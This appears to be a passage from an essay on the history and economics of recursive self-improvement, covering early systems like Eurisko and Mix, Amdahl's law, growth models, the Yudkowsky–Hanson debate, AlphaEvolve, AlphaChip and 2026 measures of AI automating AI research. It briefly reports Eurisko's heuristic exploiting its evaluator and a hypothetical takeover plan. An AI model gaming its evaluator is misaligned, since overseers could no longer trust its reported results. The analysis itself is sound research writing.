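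Few of these systems combined good measurement with the ability to change how they made improvements. ATLAS and the systems of Thompson and Higuchi took measurements on real hardware, but none could alter its own search. Eurisko could alter nearly everything, but one of its own heuristics exploited a weakness in its evaluator. The main exception is the success-story algorithm, which judged changes to itself by a reward it could not edit, though only in small simulated worlds.

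A practical reason for this pattern is that testing a circuit takes seconds, but testing a change to the improver means running the improver and seeing what it produces. Suppose Thompson had wanted to know whether a different mutation rate worked better. One run took about two weeks of testing, and because luck affects every run, he might have needed five runs at each rate. Comparing two mutation rates would then have taken about 20 weeks.

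Systems that could change their own improver did not show larger gains either. Synthesis, which had a fixed code generator, ran one test program 56 times as fast as SunOS did, while Mix made its own generator 1.5 times as fast and Tierra's programs made their copying 5.75 times as efficient. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but Synthesis shows that a system could be very useful without changing its improver.

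### When gains compound

An improver that can keep changing could still stall if its gains shrank too fast, as could Good's chain of machines. Suppose each round multiplies the improver's power by 1 + *g*. If *g* stays the same, its power grows exponentially, reaching (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its starting level after *n* rounds. If *g* halves every round, its power approaches a limit. Both cases in the table start at *g* = 0.25.

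| Round | Power if *g* stays at 0.25 | *g* in this round if it halves | Power if *g* halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.125 | 1.406 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.0625 | 1.494 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 0.0313 | 1.541 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 0.0156 | 1.565 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 0.0078 | 1.577 |
| 7 | 4.77 | 0.0039 | 1.583 |
| 8 | 5.96 | 0.0020 | 1.586 |
| 9 | 7.45 | 0.0010 | 1.588 |
| 10 | 9.31 | 0.0005 | 1.589 |

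After ten more rounds, the first improver would have about 87 times its original power, while the second would remain at 1.59 times however long it ran.

The two cases are close together after two rounds, so early gains are weak evidence of which one a system is in. The total gain isn't enough to distinguish them either. An improver that is 1.59 times as powerful after ten rounds might have gained a steady 4.7% per round, in which case it would reach 2.5 times its original power by round 20. Or its gains might have halved each round, in which case it has effectively stopped improving. Telling these apart requires measuring the improver itself after several successive rounds.

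Mix comes closest to providing such a series. Its timings give a *g* of 0.46 for the first round, and *g* is zero for the next because Mix has reached a fixed point. Eurisko has no comparable figures, only an account of what it produced.

Rounds can also get shorter. If a computer made itself 25% faster each time, and every round needed the same amount of calculation, a first round of one day would lead to rounds of 0.8 days, 0.64 days and so on. These add up to five days, so the computer would complete infinitely many rounds in that time. No real machine could do this, partly because some of the work in each round doesn't speed up with the computer.

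### Clock adjustment with a faster chip or a faster computer

We can work this out for Higuchi's clock adjustment because Higuchi's slides list how long each step took. The method made chips up to 25% faster. The middle column below assumes that the chip under test is already 25% faster, and the last column assumes that the computer running the search is already 25% faster.

| Step | Measured, seconds | With a faster chip | With a faster computer |
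|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing delay settings and test data | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Writing data to the chip | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Running the test | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| Reading the results | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Calculating the scores | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.264 |
| Total | 0.94 | 0.938 | 0.764 |

A faster chip would shorten the process by 0.2%. A faster computer would cut its 0.88 seconds of calculation to 0.704, which makes the whole process 1.23 times as fast. (This is slightly generous, because a processor with a faster clock still has to wait for its memory.)

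Higuchi's small test chips could not have run the search, but a later chip might have. In 2003, AIST planned to develop chips for practical use at 3 GHz and to try the method in mobile computers, although the aim there was to save power. If a processor tuned in this way had run the tuning software, it would have adjusted the next chip in 0.764 seconds instead of 0.94, but it would have found the same kind of delays. It also could not have made itself another 25% faster, because the first adjustment had already used the spare time between stages. So *g* would have been 0.23 once and then zero, as with a compiler.

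### Amdahl's law

The general rule behind this calculation is *Amdahl's law*. If a share *p* of a job's time becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Even if *s* is infinite, the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in a short paper, without equations, against plans for machines with many processors working side by side (Amdahl 1967). About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, and this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought designers might halve it but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. Because the housekeeping had to happen in sequence, extra processors could not speed it up, and he put the limit at five to seven times the speed of a sequential machine. Halving the share to 20% gives a limit of 1/0.2,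 or five times.

For a self-improving system, *p* is the share of each round's time that its own improvements can reduce. The last column gives the speedup if that share took no time, which is the most the system could gain.

| System | Part that might improve | Share of the time | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock adjustment | The chip under test | 1.1% | 1.01 times |
| Clock adjustment | The computer running the search | 93.6% | 15.7 times |
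| Dynamo | Dynamo's own work | Under 1.5% | Under 1.02 times |
| Synthesis, opening the null device | Generating code | About 40% | 1.7 times |
| CAM-Brain Machine, as planned | Evolving a module | 0.3% | 1.003 times |

*Dynamo*, by Bala, Duesterwald and Banerjia, reports an average overhead of less than 1.5% of running time on the SPECint95 benchmarks. Dynamo made ordinary programs about 9% faster on average, and over 22% faster in the best cases. If it had sped up its own code by 22%, the overhead would have fallen from 1.5% to about 1.2%, which hardly anyone would have noticed. Its designers therefore lost very little by not having it optimise itself.

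There might have been more to gain on *go* and *vortex*, two programs that kept moving to new paths until Dynamo stopped optimising them. A Dynamo with less overhead could perhaps have continued. But most of the overhead came from choosing the paths and very little from optimising them, so a better optimiser alone would not have helped.

For Synthesis, Massalin and Pu report that opening the null device, the simplest case, took 49 microseconds. Finding the name took about 60% of that time, and generating the code took about 40%. The last row compares the half-hour of a designer's work planned for each module with 5.5 seconds of machine time. Thompson's PC would have done no better, because nearly all the time was spent playing tones to the chip.

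Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but a faster improver could do a bigger job. In the time that clock adjustment took to run 20 generations, the faster computer could have run about 24. The extra generations would help only if the search still had improvements to find. The law also assumes that the slow part stays slow. Amdahl acknowledged that engineers often get past a bottleneck eventually, but he argued that bottlenecks remain because they are hard to remove.

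Because part of each round takes a fixed amount of time, infinitely many rounds also could not fit into five days. In clock adjustment, writing, testing and reading together took 0.06 seconds per round. If nothing shortened those steps, a thousand rounds would take at least a minute, even with an infinitely fast computer.

### Growth models of research feedback

Economists have recently modelled the same problem for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how the speed of progress depends on the level of technology, *A*. Its key quantity is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which progress speeds up when *A* rises by 1% and outside inputs such as human labour stay fixed.

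Suppose *A* doubles. If the elasticity is 1, yearly progress also doubles, so *A* keeps growing at the same percentage rate, *g*. If the elasticity is 0.5, yearly progress rises to only 1.41 times its former level, and *g* falls to about 71% of its former value. If it is 1.5, yearly progress rises to 2.83 times its former level, and *g* increases. For any elasticity below 1, *g* shrinks as *A* grows.

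The elasticity can also change along the way. In one of their examples, AI speeds up only one of two necessary processes, and the costs of the two add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

If both *A*₁ and *A*₂ start at 2, *A* is 1. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises *A* to 1.82, but further improvements to it cannot raise *A* above 2. This limit is another example of Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress may accelerate at first and then stall until something improves the other process.

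They also estimate where AI research stands using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For progress to accelerate without more people or computing power, they calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and they roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% since coding agents arrived. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and they think the feedback has been getting stronger. Even a rough estimate like this requires measuring how much each advance helped with the next one, and the published results for most of the early systems report only the advances themselves.

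A second model adds the delay before an improvement starts to help. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines this delay with the strength of the feedback and with how much harder further improvement becomes as capability rises. The delay varied widely among the early systems. AutoDoG's better ways of making offspring might help only generations later. A faster GCC could speed up the very next build, but its improvement still stopped after one round.

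## Whether these systems were early stages of recursive self-improvement

GCC gained from only one round of self-improvement, and that limit may apply to every later system that works on its own code, or only to compilers. People who argued about recursive self-improvement in the 2000s had the same difficulty generalizing from the history of tools. They disagreed about whether an AI that redesigned itself would follow the earlier pattern, in which tools had always helped to make better tools and growth had mostly been gradual.

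### Better tools and the same designers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it would not. In 2001 he described *seed AI*, a program that could start well below human level because it was built to understand and modify itself. In 2008 he defended the idea in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they shared.

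Yudkowsky mainly argued that human brains had always stayed roughly the same while technology improved. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse in the 1960s and hoped that his team would use its tools to build better tools. Yudkowsky said that a mouse speeds up pointing but doesn't improve the thinking of the person who designs the next device, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would become better at designing further improvements.

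Synthesis fits this description well. It made programs faster, but Massalin still had to work out every template herself. If Yudkowsky is right, the modest results of such tools are weak evidence about a machine that can improve its own ability to design.

Hanson replied by imagining a company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another and plans to keep the tools to itself until it can take over the world. He asked what evidence could persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working, when loops of tools that help improve each other are everywhere. In the early 1990s, for example, Intel's engineers tested the Pentium's design on machines built from FPGAs, and faster processors then ran the software other engineers used to design the next FPGAs. Sometimes a loop is short and strong, and its tools improve very quickly for a while. Hanson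 claimed that these bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy. Otherwise the gains spread, and no single project gets far ahead.

GCC and Mix look like bursts of this sort, since each had about the shortest loop possible and was finished after one round. Transmeta illustrates the rest of Hanson's argument. Its translator was clever, but the company competed with an industry whose processors kept improving for many unrelated reasons.

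Yudkowsky answered that an economy shares its gains partly because people can't do anything else with them. Nobody can copy an engineer's insight into another engineer's head, whereas a program can merge an improvement into itself and run on more machines. He also expected that an insight into one AI's design might be useless to a rival with a different design. This is a real difference between AI minds and companies, but none of the early systems was capable enough to test it.

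### A chain reaction that dies out

Mix and Eurisko both changed their own improvers and still stalled, so Yudkowsky's point about fixed brains doesn't account for all the early systems that stalled. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. He expected any young AI to do the same unless its programmers kept pushing it until it was good enough for each improvement to lead to more than one other.

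In a 2013 report he compared this threshold to the one in a nuclear reactor. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a *k* of about 1.0006, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. In a slightly smaller pile of the same uranium and graphite, it would have died out.

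So a long record of failures doesn't rule out success just past the threshold. But by the same reasoning, almost no evidence can count against the theory, since every system that stalls can be classed as below the threshold. Fermi's group avoided this problem by measuring the reaction as they added layers. Below the threshold, each starting fission leads to 1/(1 − *k*) fissions in total, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. The physicists could therefore tell in advance roughly when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody took comparable measurements of Eurisko.

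An experiment with language models gives the threshold idea some support. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* lists STOP, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, among the digital precedents for its subject. STOP is a short program that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the best. When Zelikman and colleagues applied it to its own source code, repeated rounds produced better improvers on average with GPT-4 but worse ones with the weaker GPT-3.5. The experiment was small, and they said it was not full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changed. Still, whether the same loop made the improvers better or worse depended on the ability of whatever proposed the changes, which in the 1990s was usually random mutation or a small set of rules.

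In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky also tried to estimate the returns from better thinking. He argued that they do not fall quickly, because natural selection produced human brains from ape brains in a few million years, without an enormous increase in size, and the resulting difference in ability was huge. Hanson attributes much of that difference to culture, which lets people accumulate what others have learned. On that view, the human case is stronger evidence for the value of sharing knowledge than for the power of a single improving mind.

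### Methods that can be extended

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out what must be true for Good's argument to work. He argues that people who build an AI about as intelligent as themselves can go on to build a more intelligent one only if they used an *extendible* method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because it produces human intelligence but parents can't adjust it to produce much more. Copying a brain into software might have the same limitation, while programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably don't.

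For self-improvement to continue beyond that point, a rise in intelligence must also bring a proportional rise in the ability to design intelligence. Otherwise the gains will shrink, as they did in the halving series. Chalmers allows that this could happen, and that designers could reach a point where no better design is within reach, as Tierra's 30-instruction copiers did.

A common objection is that intelligence may not be one quantity. A system could become far better at writing fast code without getting better at deciding what code to write. Chalmers replies that his argument requires only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, as long as other important abilities rise with it. Cunningham and colleagues treat whether those other abilities would rise as an open question. In one of their models, AI quickly improves at the narrow skills that speed up AI research, such as optimising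 algorithms, while its usefulness in the rest of the economy lags.

Most of the early methods were poor candidates for early stages of recursive self-improvement by Chalmers's standard. GCC's optimiser had nothing left to do after one round. OOPS could in principle search for longer programs, but the search soon became far too slow. Koza's genetic programming came closest, since it kept producing better results on faster computers, but those gains depended on Koza buying the computers.

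Training large neural networks is a much better candidate for an early stage of recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that capability has risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, multiplying compute by about 2.7 has added roughly 6.5 points. No system of the 1990s had a method that worked so predictably over such a range. But each further gain of that size requires about 2.7 times as much compute as the last, and so far factories and investors have supplied it.

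### Yampolskiy's three kinds of program

In 2015 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, divided programs that change themselves into three kinds. *Self-modifying* programs change their code without getting better, for instance to hide a virus from detection. *Self-improving* programs get better within limits that someone else has set, by adjusting parameters or searching with a fixed algorithm. *Recursively self-improving* programs can repeatedly replace their own algorithm with a completely different one, and each version is better than the original at producing the next. He wrote that no working program of the third kind was known.

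The EDVAC-style loop belongs to the first kind, and ATLAS and Thompson's genetic algorithm belong to the second. Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine are harder to place, because they could rewrite much of how they made changes but never replaced all of the underlying system. The definition's requirement of wholesale replacement is a weakness for historical purposes, because it rules out early stages whatever the record contains.

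Systems of the third kind are still rare. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed outside standard. Few systems also rewrote their own standard without a person reviewing the result. Some of the automated research systems they surveyed got better results from one campaign to the next without accumulating any knowledge of method.

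Yampolskiy also looked for limits to self-improvement, and he discusses an argument by Matt Mahoney. Suppose a program uses no randomness, receives nothing from outside, and rewrites itself a million times. Anyone who has the original program and the number 1,000,000 can reproduce the final version by running the original for that many rounds. Writing down the number takes about 20 bits, so the final version can contain only about 20 bits of information that the original didn't.

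This explains why a sealed system can't discover facts about the world, but the limit is much weaker than it appears. Mix's compiler generator contained no new information in this sense and still did its job faster. Programs that learn chess by playing themselves become very strong from little more than the rules. A system that takes measurements isn't sealed. ATLAS found which block sizes suited a processor by timing them, and Thompson's search gained information about one corner of a chip.

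### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a better test of these positions than any of the early systems because it works on the software and chips it depends on. A person gives it a program, marks the parts that may change and writes code to score each version. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes edits. AlphaEvolve runs the edited programs, stores the ones that score well and includes some of them in the next prompt to Gemini. It also evolves the instructions in these prompts, using changes Gemini suggests, so a small part of AlphaEvolve itself changes during a run.

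Google applied it to several parts of its own computing. The developers, Alexander Novikov and colleagues, reported these results.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing recovered |
| The rule for dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | The routine ran 23% faster, and training took 1% less time |
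| A routine for running language models on graphics chips | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit for a Google AI chip | Unneeded bits removed, no speed gain published |

The second row is the same problem ATLAS addressed, finding block sizes that suit the chip. Faster matrix multiplication did not speed up ATLAS's generator in 1998, but it speeds up AlphaEvolve, whose proposals come from a neural network that spends most of its running time multiplying matrices.

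The faster routine saves little training time. If it ran 1.23 times as fast and this cut training time by 1%, it must have taken up only about 5% of training time before, so even making it instantaneous would shorten training by only about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues mention a similar limit. If a routine already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can be made at most twice as fast on that chip.

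Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much these gains could raise the next model's score. Saving 1% of training time lets Google train that model with about 1% more computing, which would raise its score by less than a tenth of a point under the 6.5-point rule. The 0.7% recovered in the data centres could raise it more, because it is a share of all Google's computing, and training uses only part of that. If training used a tenth of the total and got everything that was recovered, it would have 7% more computing, which would raise the score by a little under half a point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

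This leaves out engineers' time, which may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve reduced the work of tuning such routines from months to days, and engineers can spend the time they save on other improvements. But they call the gains moderate and say the feedback to the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. They also note that standard design software independently found the same simplification to the chip at a later stage.

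Google reported all the results itself, though it had little reason to invent a gain of 1%. By the four questions, AlphaEvolve resembles Stephenson's evolved compiler formulas, with a far better source of changes and an evaluator that people wrote. The changes reach the improver only after engineers have put them into the next model or chip. Hanson would see this as an ordinary loop of tools inside one large company. Yudkowsky's distinction still applies in part, because the loop now includes the model that proposes the changes, although so far the changes mostly make that model cheaper to run.

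### AlphaChip and the argument about its results

Google's AlphaChip seems to form a similar loop in hardware, since it helps design TPUs, the chips on which Google trains its AI models. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described the method in 2021, and Google named it AlphaChip in 2024. It places the large blocks of a chip design, mostly memories, one at a time on an empty rectangle. Another program then fits the small cells around them, and AlphaChip receives a score based mainly on how long and how crowded the wires are. It trains on earlier layouts before it starts on a new one. Google has used it for several generations of TPUs.

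In 2024 Google published figures for three of these chips. AlphaChip's layouts used less wire than human experts' layouts by 3.2% in 10 blocks of the first chip, 4.5% in 15 blocks of the second and 6.2% in 25 blocks of the third. Compounding would produce rising gains like these, and none of the early systems has a comparable series. But the blocks and the human layouts were different each time, and AlphaChip had more examples to learn from, which would produce the same pattern even if better chips made no difference. In the published experiments it trained on graphics chips and ordinary processors, so a better TPU would not have made it faster. Using 6% less wire in some blocks also doesn't make a chip 6% faster.

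Other researchers doubt that the learning helped at all. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, including Andrew Kahng, rebuilt as much of the method as they could from what Google had released. They found that simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually produced better layouts. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued separately that the original comparisons did not support Google's claims. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had skipped the training on earlier layouts, used far less computing power and tested older kinds of chip.

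The reply has merit, because a method that is supposed to learn from experience can't show its advantage without it. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and the method's defenders had worked on it themselves. Google keeps its TPU designs confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison that matters most.

The dispute matters for self-improvement because only AlphaChip's learning could compound. If simulated annealing does as well, Google could get equally good layouts from a method that never improves. Layout is also a small part of producing a chip. Another company manufactures Google's TPUs, using machines from other companies, so AlphaChip can't change most of the self-improvement loop.

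### How much AI research AI does

By 2026, AI companies had begun to measure how much of their own research AI was doing. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an R&D Automation Index with a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where no person does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude was at AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, Claude does large pieces of work under close direction.

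None of it was rated AL5, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would require a system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, and says in its September post that its own models made them. Eurisko's worth numbers show what can go wrong when a system rates its own contribution, although Anthropic's staff could check these results.

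The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up some of the rest, but people still have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint, which Anthropic called a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

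Companies often define recursive self-improvement by autonomy. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes it as an AI system improving itself with little or no human help. This differs from improvements speeding up later improvements, and either can happen without the other. Cunningham and colleagues point out that fully automated research could still slow down if ideas became harder to find. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. METR, which evaluates AI systems, also doubts that staff can give well-calibrated answers to surveys like the one Anthropic relied on.

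Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is the nearest thing yet to Fermi's measurements. It comes from multiplying three numbers:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1.

They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. The third is the 6.5 from the relation between compute and capability. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their requirement of 15% per point.

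Their estimate of 9% per point is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The best Claude model had gained 16 points since early 2025, and a 9% gain per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers gave a figure of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

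With 9%, the product of the three numbers is about 0.6. If this product is treated as Yudkowsky's *k*, one extra point of capability would lead to another 0.6 of a point, then 0.35, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points including the first. This would be a useful amplification of the original gain, but not a chain reaction. The interpretation is rough because the product can change as AI improves, and the three inputs come from different years and kinds of data.

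In September 2026, Anthropic similarly found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. There are signs of strengthening feedback, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison between researchers' decisions about what to try next and Claude's. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and one from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall, because it sees no flattening. That is weak evidence, since progress can look steady for several rounds before the gains shrink.

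### Descent and resemblance

A system could count as an early stage of recursive self-improvement because later developers built on it, or only because it worked in a similar way to later systems. Ren and colleagues argue for continuity from Good and Eurisko, through Schmidhuber's learning programs, to today's agents. In their view, the older systems improved themselves within narrow domains and lacked the general medium that language models now supply.

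Some links in that line are documented. Zhang and colleagues named the Darwin Gödel Machine after Schmidhuber's design and adopted its aim, but not its mechanism, the proof searcher. The archive, on which much of the system's improvement depended, came from research on evolution. AlphaEvolve descends from genetic programming, as its developers acknowledge. It drops random crossover but keeps the population, scoring and selection.

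Other links are resemblances noticed afterwards. In 1991 Schmidhuber described a neural network that set the weights of a second network as it ran. Ren and colleagues connect this with how language models pick up a new task from examples in a prompt. The two are mathematically related, but Ren and colleagues say that researchers identified the early network as a kind of Transformer, the design behind language models, only in retrospect. The shared equation shows that the older idea was sound, but not that anyone used it to build the newer system.

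Hardly any work on recursive self-improvement descends from this hardware. AlphaChip learns to arrange blocks in a chip design, and AlphaEvolve edited the text of a circuit description, which engineers then checked by the usual methods. Neither tries out random configurations on a physical chip, as Thompson did, nor grows networks like de Garis's. Even in robotics, where physical trials are normal, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* found no study that had isolated a gain due to recursion.

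The techniques that AI developers adopted came mainly from systems that could not improve their own methods of improvement. PyTorch, which many researchers use to train neural networks, can generate several versions of a matrix routine, time them on the user's machine and keep the fastest, as ATLAS did. It also compiles code for the particular shapes of data that a program uses, which is the idea behind Massalin's kernel routines. The people who developed these methods wanted faster programs, and most made no claims about recursive self-improvement.
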